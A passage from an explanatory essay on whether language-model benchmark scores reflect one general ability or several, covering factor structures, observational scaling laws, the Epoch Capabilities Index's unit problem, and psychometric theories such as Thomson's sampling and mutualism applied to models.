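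Parallel analysis might also have kept fewer than eight factors in Maimon and colleagues' table. In random data with 60 models and 44 tasks, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3.4 and the eighth largest just under 2. To keep the eighth factor, parallel analysis would therefore require an eigenvalue nearly twice Kaiser's cutoff of 1.

The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. A factor can appear only if at least two tests share something the others lack. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten benchmarks, with only one dedicated to following instructions, one to long documents and one to competition mathematics. If models had a separate ability for each of these, the analysis would treat it as variance unique to one benchmark, and no rule could recover it. Maimon and colleagues had many reading and summarising tasks, so they could find a document factor.

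Haznitrama and colleagues found some evidence of abilities that their general factor doesn't capture. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. One of the tests asks for the missing piece of a visual pattern, and its picture version correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to establish a second factor, but the result suggests that ten text benchmarks can miss one. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts groups of humans on the same scale as models, but its one-axis version leaves out benchmarks that people find easy.

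Both counts are reasonable answers to different questions, but neither estimates how many abilities language models have. The count of one describes how far a single number can summarise results on ten difficult text benchmarks, while the count of eight describes how finely a broad collection of tasks can be divided before extra factors become redundant.

### Combining general and specific abilities

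Models could have both a general ability and more specific ones, and there are three common ways to represent this.

In a correlated-factor model, each test depends on one specific ability, and the abilities can correlate with one another for any reason. There is no general factor. A hierarchical model explains those correlations by adding a general factor *g* above the specific abilities. Each specific ability is

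*fₖ = γₖ g + dₖ*

where *γₖ* measures how strongly that ability depends on *g*, and *dₖ* is the part of it that does not. The general factor affects scores only through the specific abilities. In a bifactor model it affects them directly:

*xᵢ = λᵢ g + μᵢ sₖ + eᵢ*

Each test depends on *g* and on one specific factor *sₖ*, and all the factors are uncorrelated.

In the earlier example of algebra, geometry, history and geography, all three models reproduce the original correlations equally well. The correlated-factor model is the solution with one factor for each pair of subjects, and its two factors correlate at 0.66. In the hierarchical model, each of these factors loads on *g* at 0.81, which accounts for their correlation because 0.81 × 0.81 is 0.66. In the bifactor model, each benchmark loads on *g* at 0.69 and on its specific factor at 0.50. The correlation between benchmarks from different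 pairs is then 0.69², or 0.48, and the correlation within a pair is 0.69² + 0.50², or 0.73.

Larger test batteries can distinguish a hierarchical model from a bifactor model, but the comparison favors the bifactor model. It drops the hierarchical model's requirement that the balance between general and specific influence be the same for every test in a group, so it always reproduces the correlations at least as well, whether or not it is closer to the truth.

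The same factor name also means different things in different statistical models. In a correlated-factor model, the mathematics factor is mathematical ability as a whole. In a bifactor model, it is only what mathematics tests have in common beyond the general factor, so an AI system could be excellent at mathematics and have an average score on that factor.

### Six structures on one leaderboard

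*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared these structures on a much larger scale, using 4,287 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of freely available models. The leaderboard has six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), IFEval (following instructions), BBH (a mix of difficult tasks), MuSR (informal multi-step reasoning), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH Level 5 (hard school mathematics).

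Most factor studies analyse one score per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers to individual questions, so they could test whether the questions in a benchmark belong together. They drew 400 random samples of questions and fitted six structures: the three above, unrelated abilities for each benchmark, a single general factor, and a bifactor model whose specific factors could correlate.

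As a control, they shuffled the labels showing which benchmark each question came from and refitted the structures. If the specific factors represent what the benchmarks measure, the fit should get much worse. They also predicted held-out answers, measuring accuracy by AUC as Desai and colleagues did.

| Structure | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled labels | AUC, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated abilities | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
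| Single general factor | 0.76 | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

A model that treats the benchmarks as unrelated, as leaderboards implicitly do when they report each score separately, fits the correlations worst by far. It still predicts held-out answers as well as the bifactor model does, so good prediction doesn't show that a structure is right. The most flexible model fits the correlations best but predicts much worse. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model as a compromise between fit, prediction and simplicity.

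Shuffling the benchmark labels weakens the case for the bifactor model's specific factors. Moving from a single factor to the bifactor model raises the CFI by 0.08, and nearly half of that gain remains when the labels are shuffled. Even then, the bifactor model fits about as well as correlated factors with the correct labels. The labels do carry information, since shuffling them lowers the fit of every structure that uses them, but much of the bifactor model's advantage comes from having more parameters to adjust.

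Only two of the six specific factors could be measured with much reliability. In new samples of questions, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. The specific factors for instruction following and mathematics reached 0.68 and 0.62, while the other four were below 0.30. Even in the best-fitting structures, some questions were more closely related than the factors could explain, sometimes across different benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues suspect that shared quirks of the evaluation, as well as overlapping abilities, caused these extra relationships.

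They also separated the sources of variation in the benchmark scores. Differences between benchmarks, mostly in difficulty, accounted for 43% of the variance. The contributor accounted for 8.6%, more than the model's architecture (4.2%) and the type of tuning or deployment (1.9%) combined, and about 15% of the variance that remains after removing differences between benchmarks. The contributor category combines the account that submitted a model with records of whether the model is still available, so it is a rough stand-in for undocumented choices about data and training. Many entries from one contributor may share a recipe, and treating them as independent in a factor analysis could make the effects of that recipe look like an ability.

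The general factor rose more with model size than any of the specific factors did. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor, and this estimate was very stable across samples of questions. The knowledge factor for MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52, but that estimate was less reliable. The other five factors changed by between −0.08 and 0.13, with low reliability. Hardy and colleagues describe the relation for MuSR as slightly negative, but the slope in their table is +0.04 and close to pure noise.

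They suggest that size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning, because the specific factors for GPQA and BBH hardly grow with it. This inference is risky in a bifactor model, because if reasoning helps on all six benchmarks, it is part of the general factor, which grows strongly with size. The flat slopes show only that larger models gain little on GPQA and BBH beyond what their general improvement would predict.

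Ranking models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average also changes which models are at the top. After Hardy and colleagues controlled for size, contributor and tuning, the ranking on the general factor correlated at 0.86 with the original ranking, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. They caution that bifactor models tend to overestimate general factors in human data, and that nobody has tested whether the same happens with language models.

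### What recurs across the studies

The most robust finding is that benchmark scores correlate positively, and usually strongly. The average correlation was 0.56 for the GPT-3-era models that Burnell and colleagues studied and 0.73 for the later models that Ilić and Gignac studied. Epoch AI's median correlation is also 0.73. A strong general dimension appears in both parallel analysis and bifactor models, and in sets of six to 12 benchmarks. Even the three factors from 2023 have correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 with each other, which is consistent with a weaker general factor above them.

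Ilić and Gignac also found a link with model size. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with their general factor but only 0.11 with their knowledge and reading factor, a contrast similar to that in the leaderboard data. Burnell and colleagues found that size correlated positively with all three of their factors. All of this evidence is observational, and larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways.

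Repeated evidence also indicates that one general factor misses some of the differences between models. In the 2023 data, instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning scores but worse language modelling. On the leaderboard, using a chat template (a standard format for conversations) was associated with a large rise in the specific factor for instruction following and, less reliably, a fall in the one for MuSR. If models differed only in a single ability, training choices could not be linked to gains on some tests and losses on others.

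The number and names of the specific factors are much less stable. Burnell and colleagues and Maimon and colleagues both find that two news summarisation tasks and a conversational reading task load on the same factor. But GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has a loading of 0.96 on the reasoning factor in the first study, while in the second it is split between specialist knowledge (0.46) and precision (0.39). HellaSwag asks models to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene. Burnell and colleagues place it under comprehension and Maimon and colleagues under general language understanding, while Ilić and Gignac had classified it as fluid reasoning before their analysis.

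"Reasoning" is the least settled of these names. It covers mathematics, truthfulness and social bias in one study and mainly graduate-level science in another. Ilić and Gignac found no reasoning factor separate from the general one, and the specific factors that Hardy and colleagues extracted from GPQA and BBH were too unreliable to measure anything well. These studies do not establish a common reasoning factor, so a claim that one model reasons better than another needs to specify the tests behind it.

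## What successful prediction shows

Researchers can extract a few dimensions from one set of benchmarks and use them to predict how well models do on other tasks. These predictions mostly succeed, and they ought to fail if the dimensions were an arbitrary grouping, so the dimensions probably reflect something real in the models. This argument doesn't depend on the number or names of the dimensions, which studies disagree about.

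The argument is weakest where it infers real latent structure from successful prediction. A successful prediction supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the alternatives made success less likely, and a construct that only summarizes scores might predict performance on new tasks just as well.

### Observational scaling laws

The best-known evidence comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it, usually training compute, meaning the total amount of calculation. Within one family, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, errors fall smoothly as compute grows. But most families have only a few members, and some gain much more than others from the same compute, so it is hard to fit one law to all of them. Ruan and colleagues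 assume that all families share a few capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. Their method has three steps:

1. Run a PCA on a table of ordinary benchmark scores. A model's values on the leading components form its capability vector *S*.
2. Check that *S* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C* within each family: *S ≈ θ log C + ν*. Each family has its own slope *θ* and starting level *ν*.
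3. Take a task that played no part in the PCA and fit *E ≈ hσ(βᵀS + α)*, where *E* is the error rate on that task.

In the last formula, *βᵀS* is a weighted sum of the components, with weights *β* chosen to suit the task, and *α* shifts the curve sideways. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant *h* caps the error rate, since even a weak model may guess some answers correctly, but *h* came out as 1 in most of the experiments. Kearns points out that this is the usual formula for benchmark scaling, with capabilities in place of scale.

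The shape of the curve explains why steady improvement can look sudden. Raising the weighted sum from −6 to −4 increases a model's success rate only from 0.2% to 1.8%, while an equal rise from −1 to 1 increases it from 27% to 73%.

This prediction is limited because someone must already have tested some models on the new task to fit *β* and *α*, and the method also requires the target model's own scores on the ordinary benchmarks. It doesn't require the model's compute, because step 2 only supports interpreting *S* as a measure of scale. Ruan and colleagues could therefore include GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published.

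Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models, not further trained to follow instructions, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks were MMLU for general knowledge; ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense; GSM8K for mathematics; HumanEval for programming; TruthfulQA for truthfulness; and XWinograd for multilingual ability. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues call these three components general, reasoning and programming capability. In families with consistent training methods, log compute accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the first component.

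As Tom Swift's boxes showed, a high share of explained variance proves little, so the held-out tests matter more. In most of these tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. They chose four tasks that other researchers had called "emergent" because success on them seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they made prediction harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and dropping GSM8K from the PCA. The components predicted the rise in performance on all four tasks much more accurately than training compute did.

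They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, where a model has to act over many rounds. They held out the top tenth of the models, including GPT-4 on both benchmarks and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The predictions were accurate, but a tenth of the models is a very small test set. In a third test, the method predicted the improvement stronger models would get from writing out their reasoning before answering.

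In the strongest check, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit them. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up, which makes it unlikely that they had tuned the method to the models they already had. The result doesn't show that the formulas would work for models built differently, since the new models were mostly bigger and better versions of the same kind of system.

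Ruan and colleagues also conclude that programming ability drives agent performance, because HumanEval received a large weight in predicting both agent benchmarks. The weights don't establish this, because when benchmarks are correlated, a score can be useful for prediction even if the ability it measures doesn't drive performance. Improving only a model's programming might not make it a better agent.

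### Later tests and rival predictors

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. The best one predicts the first component from a model's release date, and then the score from the component. Using an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons between models, instead of the component worked almost as well. The study forecast that by early 2026 agents would solve 55% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, or 85% if developers put more effort into getting the best performance from the models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the components with latent skills and gives a range for each prediction about an untested model.

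The largest test, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), uses 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The paper's method, BenchPress, uses a technique from film recommendation systems. It predicts a missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level and a correction based on two latent dimensions. Two dimensions gave the best predictions, and adding more made them worse.

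Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and compared many predictors, some of which use no latent dimensions at all:

| Method | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| Average score on each benchmark | 10.04 |
| Observational scaling law, after filling every gap in the table | 12.17 |
| Observational scaling law, using the eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.94 |
| GPT-5.5, shown five similar models with all names removed | 4.70 |
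| Separate regressions on the most correlated benchmarks | 4.64 |
| BenchPress | 4.63 |

The comparison is a little unfair to observational scaling laws, which need a nearly complete table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that these laws are better at predicting a strong model's performance from weaker models alone. The regressions also had an advantage because they predicted only 84% of the hidden scores, skipping those with too little data. Even so, the regressions match a method built on latent dimensions by using one benchmark to predict another, with no latent ability in the calculation.

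BenchPress also works for new releases. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos revealed a few scores and predicted the rest using only those scores and data from earlier models. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure understates the error of the actual predictions, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a perfect prediction. If a model has 25 known scores, revealing ten sets 40% of the errors to zero.

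Predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models most similar to the target, and when they used only the oldest third of the models to predict the newest third. They warn against reading too much into individual correlations. For example, GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of search agents, but only five models have taken both, and all five are among the strongest available.

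### One scale for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and places every model on a single scale. The statistical model behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

*score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))*

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α_b* is its slope, which measures how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 88%, and one that is 1 unit below scores 27%.

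Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method can compare models that have no benchmark in common if other models' results link them. For example, it can compare an old model with a new one if a middling model shares one benchmark with the old model and another with the new one.

The resulting scale predicts a measure outside the battery, a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long people need to do them. Capability on this scale accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

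Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what models can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Gemini models tended to have the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

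### No natural unit

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all of these and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index by convention. But it describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

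Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects to this claim. Interval sizes depend on the choice of the logistic function, which places benchmark scores of 27% and 50% one unit apart, and scores of 50% and 88% two units apart. Other curves can also fit the scores but would give different intervals. Better predictions can't settle the matter, because if we stretch the top of the capability scale and change the benchmark curves to match, every predicted score stays the same.

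Using only benchmarks with the same slope avoids part of the problem. Equal steps in capability then mean equal steps in the log-odds of a correct answer on any of them. But Lewis points out that this only gives a unit for answering mathematics questions, say, and that there is no reason mathematical ability itself should increase in the same steps. Without the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

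Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, doubling the time horizon corresponds to about 5 points on the index, so the same gain would be about 6 points, roughly a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

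The objection also affects claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. Lewis suggests that a change in the benchmarks could explain some of this increase. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared just as developers began to release models specialised in reasoning, and benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He calls this evidence far from conclusive. The acceleration itself is also uncertain, because the method Ho and colleagues used to detect it wrongly found an acceleration in 38% of simulations in which progress was steady.

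Capability could still be real even if Lewis is right about the intervals. An ability can be real if some models have more of it than others, even when nobody knows how much more, as with temperature before thermometers. But the objection means that a straight line on the index is poor evidence of steady progress in anything other than the index itself.

### When structure and prediction disagree

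Zhu tested whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure something that other benchmarks miss. Zhu ran a factor analysis and a prediction test on the same scores, and the results differed. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which on 6 July 2026 listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, 103 had scores on all three of the less widely used economic benchmarks, and 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The main results use those 96. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

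The four economic benchmarks were GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks at a computer's command line), τ³-Banking (customer service at a bank) and τ²-Bench (conversations that require using tools). Parallel analysis kept only one factor for the whole battery, because the first eigenvalue (9.53) was above the value expected from random data (1.79) but the second (0.91) was below it (1.57). The economic benchmarks therefore had no factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway and adjusted for release date, all four loaded at 0.50 or more on the same factor. But AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge that penalises made-up answers, also loaded on that factor, at 0.69, so "economic" would be a doubtful name for the factor.

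To test prediction, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and extracted three factors from the other eleven. Zhu then fitted a regression to four fifths of the models, with these factors as inputs and the left-out benchmark's scores as the output, and used it to predict the scores of the remaining fifth. The baseline was a regression on the plain average of the eleven benchmarks.

That average accounted for 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors accounted for 81%. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The mean reduction on the eight other benchmarks was 0.048, so the improvement is not specific to economic tasks.

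These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. Another linear method gave nearly the same gain. With two methods that combine many decision trees, the factors instead increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result is more credible, because the tree methods predicted worse than ridge regression even from the average alone, and 96 rows are few for methods this flexible. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified which method to use, and the reported interval doesn't account for that choice.

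The two tests can disagree because, with only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to stand out from noise, while a prediction test can detect a small but consistent improvement.

Zhu also asked how much of the dominant factor reflects newer models doing better on everything. Release date accounted for about half the variance in the models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). To adjust for this, Zhu predicted each benchmark from release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share of the common variance in the three-factor extraction fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, whereas it should have collapsed if the benchmarks shared only a trend over time.

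The interval for this drop of 14.9 points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one more than twice as large. Keeping only one configuration of each model gave a drop of 24.1 points. The adjustment for date is also hard to interpret, because newer models are more capable and the adjustment removes some of that real difference.

### A harder test

Zhu's plain average is the clearest counterexample to the main premise of the argument from prediction. Nobody thinks the average of eleven scores causes the twelfth, yet it predicts most of the twelfth's variation. A realist can reply that the average works because it estimates a real general ability well. That may be true, but other explanations would also account for this success. Suppose developers have separate teams for mathematics, coding and reading, and each team improves its own part with every release.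 Mathematics and coding scores would then predict reading scores well, even if the three had no ability in common.

If successful prediction were 90% likely under both explanations, observing it would not change the odds between them. It would still be strong evidence against the view that the grouping is arbitrary. The broad first dimension is a trustworthy basis for inferring results on new tasks, at least for models similar to those already tested. Philosophers call this property projectability. The smaller dimensions have much less support.

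A harder test would leave out a whole kind of task, so that no benchmark similar to the target could help the prediction. In Zhu's test, when one of the four economic benchmarks was missing, the other three always remained. Zeng and Papailiopoulos came closer to the harder test. They removed every other benchmark in the target's category, such as all the other mathematics tests, and found no detectable change in accuracy. This supports a broad dimension and counts against the view that the predictions depend on a separate mathematical ability.

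Another approach is to predict the scores of models built in a new way, where a dimension that merely summarizes earlier scores could fail. If the dimension is a real ability that the benchmarks still measure, it should relate to their scores in the same way for the new models. The worse predictions from old models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data are a warning sign, but old models also differ from new ones in overall strength, which makes any prediction harder.

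The most informative test is still to change the supposed ability directly, and the loadings predict how large each gain should be. Suppose that logic puzzles, word problems and science questions have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on a reasoning factor. If new training raises reasoning by half a standard deviation, the three scores should rise by about 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 standard deviations. If it only teaches the model to solve logic puzzles, the first score will rise and the other two will hardly move. The average would go up in both cases, so the developer would have to compare the gains on each test. The developer would also need a comparison model given the same amount of extra training on something else, because more training of any kind might raise all three scores. Ruan and colleagues, Zeng and Papailiopoulos, and Zhu all compared models that developers had already built, so their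 results can't replace this experiment.

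## Why benchmark scores correlate

Changing one ability and measuring the others is informative only if rival explanations of the correlations predict different results. Since 1904, psychologists have proposed several explanations for why human test scores correlate. Only some of these explanations include a general ability, but all of them predict a positive manifold, meaning that scores on different tests all correlate positively with each other. Each explanation also has a counterpart for language models.

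### A common cause or shared dice

The simplest explanation is that one general ability contributes to all the scores. Spearman (1904) inferred this in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* because pupils' results correlated across tasks as different as classics and telling musical pitches apart. He later described this ability as a kind of mental energy. The one-factor model represents the general ability as *f* and treats it as the cause of the scores.

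Spearman's main evidence was a pattern in the correlation table called a hierarchy. In a perfect hierarchy, the entries in any two columns have the same ratio in every row, excluding the diagonal entries. A single common cause produces this pattern. Spearman reasoned that narrower abilities, each affecting only some of the tests, would instead produce separate clusters of high correlations.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this reasoning assumes the clusters don't overlap. His counterexample used ten "tests", each the total of a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test only and 36 counted towards several, but no die counted towards more than five. If two tests have *n₁* and *n₂* dice, with *c* in common, their correlation is *c*/√(*n₁n₂*). Two of Thomson's tests had 20 and 21 dice with 5 in common, so they correlated at 5/√420,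 or about 0.24.

Thomson and his students threw the 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion to the scores. A general factor should give a value of about 1, and the dice gave 1.04. Thomson also calculated that his correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a similar set of tests with a true general factor. Telling the two apart would have required testing more than a thousand boys. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because the mathematics did not settle the question.

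### Thomson's sampling theory

Thomson had arranged the dice by hand, which made the example look contrived. In his later theory, the arrangement is random. Tredoux reconstructs the argument in *A Gaggle of g's* (2025). Suppose the mind contains *N* independent elements, each with variance 1, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Test 1 uses each element with probability *p₁*, and test 2 uses each with probability *p₂*, independently of test 1.

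1. On average, test 1 uses *Np₁* elements, so its variance is *Np₁*. The variance of test 2 is *Np₂*.
2. Both tests use a given element with probability *p₁p₂*, so they have *Np₁p₂* elements in common on average. Only these contribute to the covariance, which is therefore *Np₁p₂*.
3. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the expected correlation: *r = Np₁p₂*/√(*Np₁ × Np₂*) = √(*p₁p₂*).

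With 100 elements and *p₁ = p₂* = 0.6, each test uses about 60 elements, and the two tests share about 36. The correlation is 36/60, or 0.6.

A one-factor model fits these correlations because √(*p₁p₂*) is the product of √*p₁* and √*p₂*, which can serve as the tests' loadings. In the example, each loading is about 0.77. Ten such tests would have a first eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the first component would account for 64% of the variance. The data would also pass the check that needs four tests, since splitting the tests into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations gives √(*p₁p₂p₃p₄*) however they are paired. The fit is close only if there are many elements. With 100 elements, chance overlaps typically move a correlation about 0.05 away from 0.6, and with 10,000 they move it about 0.005.

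If we add up all *N* elements for each person, the total correlates with test 1 at *Np₁*/√(*N × Np₁*) = √*p₁*, which equals test 1's loading on the factor. The factor therefore behaves like the total of the whole pool, even though no single thing makes the elements rise or fall together.

Tredoux objects that the elements are just general ability divided into pieces, since any of them can contribute to any test. He adds that chance alone doesn't produce the factor, because Thomson had to assume the fractions *p₁* and *p₂*, which serve the same function as loadings. He is right that the total is a general quantity. But improving one element doesn't improve the others, whereas improving a single general ability would raise every score. The two theories therefore describe the correlations equally well but predict different effects of training.

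Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck also raised two empirical objections to sampling theory. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, though they should use few elements, and brain damage can impair one specific ability, whereas the theory seems to predict broad impairment. The brain-damage evidence is also a problem for Jensen and Eysenck's own view, because other psychologists use such evidence to argue against a single general ability.

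### Abilities that help one another

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish, but ecologists don't need a "lake quality" factor to explain this, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Abilities could do the same as children develop. Better short-term memory helps a child learn strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The model, called mutualism, is

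*dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ*

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Here *xᵢ* is the level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* is its speed of growth, *Kᵢ* is the level it would reach alone, and *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps it. Growth stops when *xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ*, so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others.

In one simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 artificial people 16 abilities with unrelated limits and set *Mᵢⱼ*, the strength with which one ability helps another, to 0.05 for every pair. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. In a second simulation, they removed the mutual help and made the limits themselves correlate at 0.5, as a general ability would. The results looked almost the same. In the first simulation, people with high scores had high limits on average, but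 one person's high average might come from memory and another's from language.

Solving the equation for this case shows that improving one ability would also improve all the others. Raising one ability's limit by 1 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19, a sixth as much.

Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, report growing evidence that mutualism explains human development better than a general ability does. They are not neutral, since van der Maas proposed the theory, but they rightly point out that one of two mathematically equivalent models can be more plausible because it fits better with what researchers know about learning.

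### A shared bottleneck

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) returns to the idea of overlap but drops the random draw. In this theory, tests need specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and a small set of executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many more tests use the executive processes than use any specific one.

Strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another, so the chances of handling each part of a problem multiply. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle and another has a 50% chance. If both have a 95% chance of handling the executive part, they solve 86% and 48% of the puzzles. If both have only a 30% chance, they solve 27% and 15%, and the gap between them shrinks from 38 points to 12. Tests with heavy executive demands therefore correlate strongly, whatever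 their subject.

Kovacs and Conway cite experiments in which people had to switch attention from one stream of letters and digits to another when a cue appeared. Some could recite the rule before and after the task but failed to follow it. Nearly everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 failed in this way, and almost no one above 100 did.

Kovacs and Conway conclude that the general factor results from the correlations between tests rather than causing them, although they treat the specific abilities as real. Their theory predicts that tests will correlate more strongly in groups with weaker executive processes.

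### The counterparts in language models

A common cause of models' scores would have to vary between models and affect nearly every task. Ilić and Gignac suggest a "common underlying efficiency" in processing information. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* suggests the transformer architecture and training to predict text, but almost all the models in these studies share both, so neither can explain why some score higher than others. The common cause would have to be how well the shared design works in each model, or how large the model is.

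Sampling theory applies easily to language models. The elements would be the facts, techniques and ways of phrasing things that models learn from text, and two benchmarks would correlate because they use some of the same elements. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) offers some support. It found that models' perplexity on selected words from web text, a measure of how badly they predict those words, predicts their benchmark scores. This fits sampling theory, but it also fits a common cause, since a generally better model should predict most text better.

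The elements could instead be processes inside the model that many tasks reuse. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the parts of five small models that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and then switched those parts off. With their main method, switching off the large components (attention heads and whole processing blocks) that mattered most for a task lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 points more than switching off the ones that mattered most for other tasks. For individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. This suggests that the large components serve many tasks, while the neurons mostly serve one. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding that tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, share more neurons than tasks in different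 domains.

This is weaker evidence for sampling than it seems. Li and Subramani's two methods often identified different components as important. The components found for two different tasks with one method were more similar than those found for the same task with both methods. A shared component may also do different things in each task, as *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found for attention heads. More fundamentally, reusing components within one model doesn't make scores correlate across models. The reused components must also work better in some models than in others, which these experiments did not test.

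Mutualism could operate during training. A model that has learned to follow an argument can learn more from a mathematics textbook, and the mathematics may help it with code. This is plausible, but showing it would require measuring several abilities throughout training, because scores from finished models reflect only the end result.

Instruction following is the closest counterpart to an executive bottleneck, because a model that loses track of the question or ignores the required answer format will fail in every subject. The perplexity study found that benchmarks meant to test logic often measure instruction following instead, as process overlap would predict. Process overlap also predicts higher correlations in weaker groups, but the evidence for this is mixed. Contrary to the prediction, correlations were higher for the later models that Ilić and Gignac studied than for the GPT-3-era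 models in Burnell and colleagues' data, although the tests differed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a weaker general factor among the newest models, but that group includes only four models.

### Deep and contingent worlds

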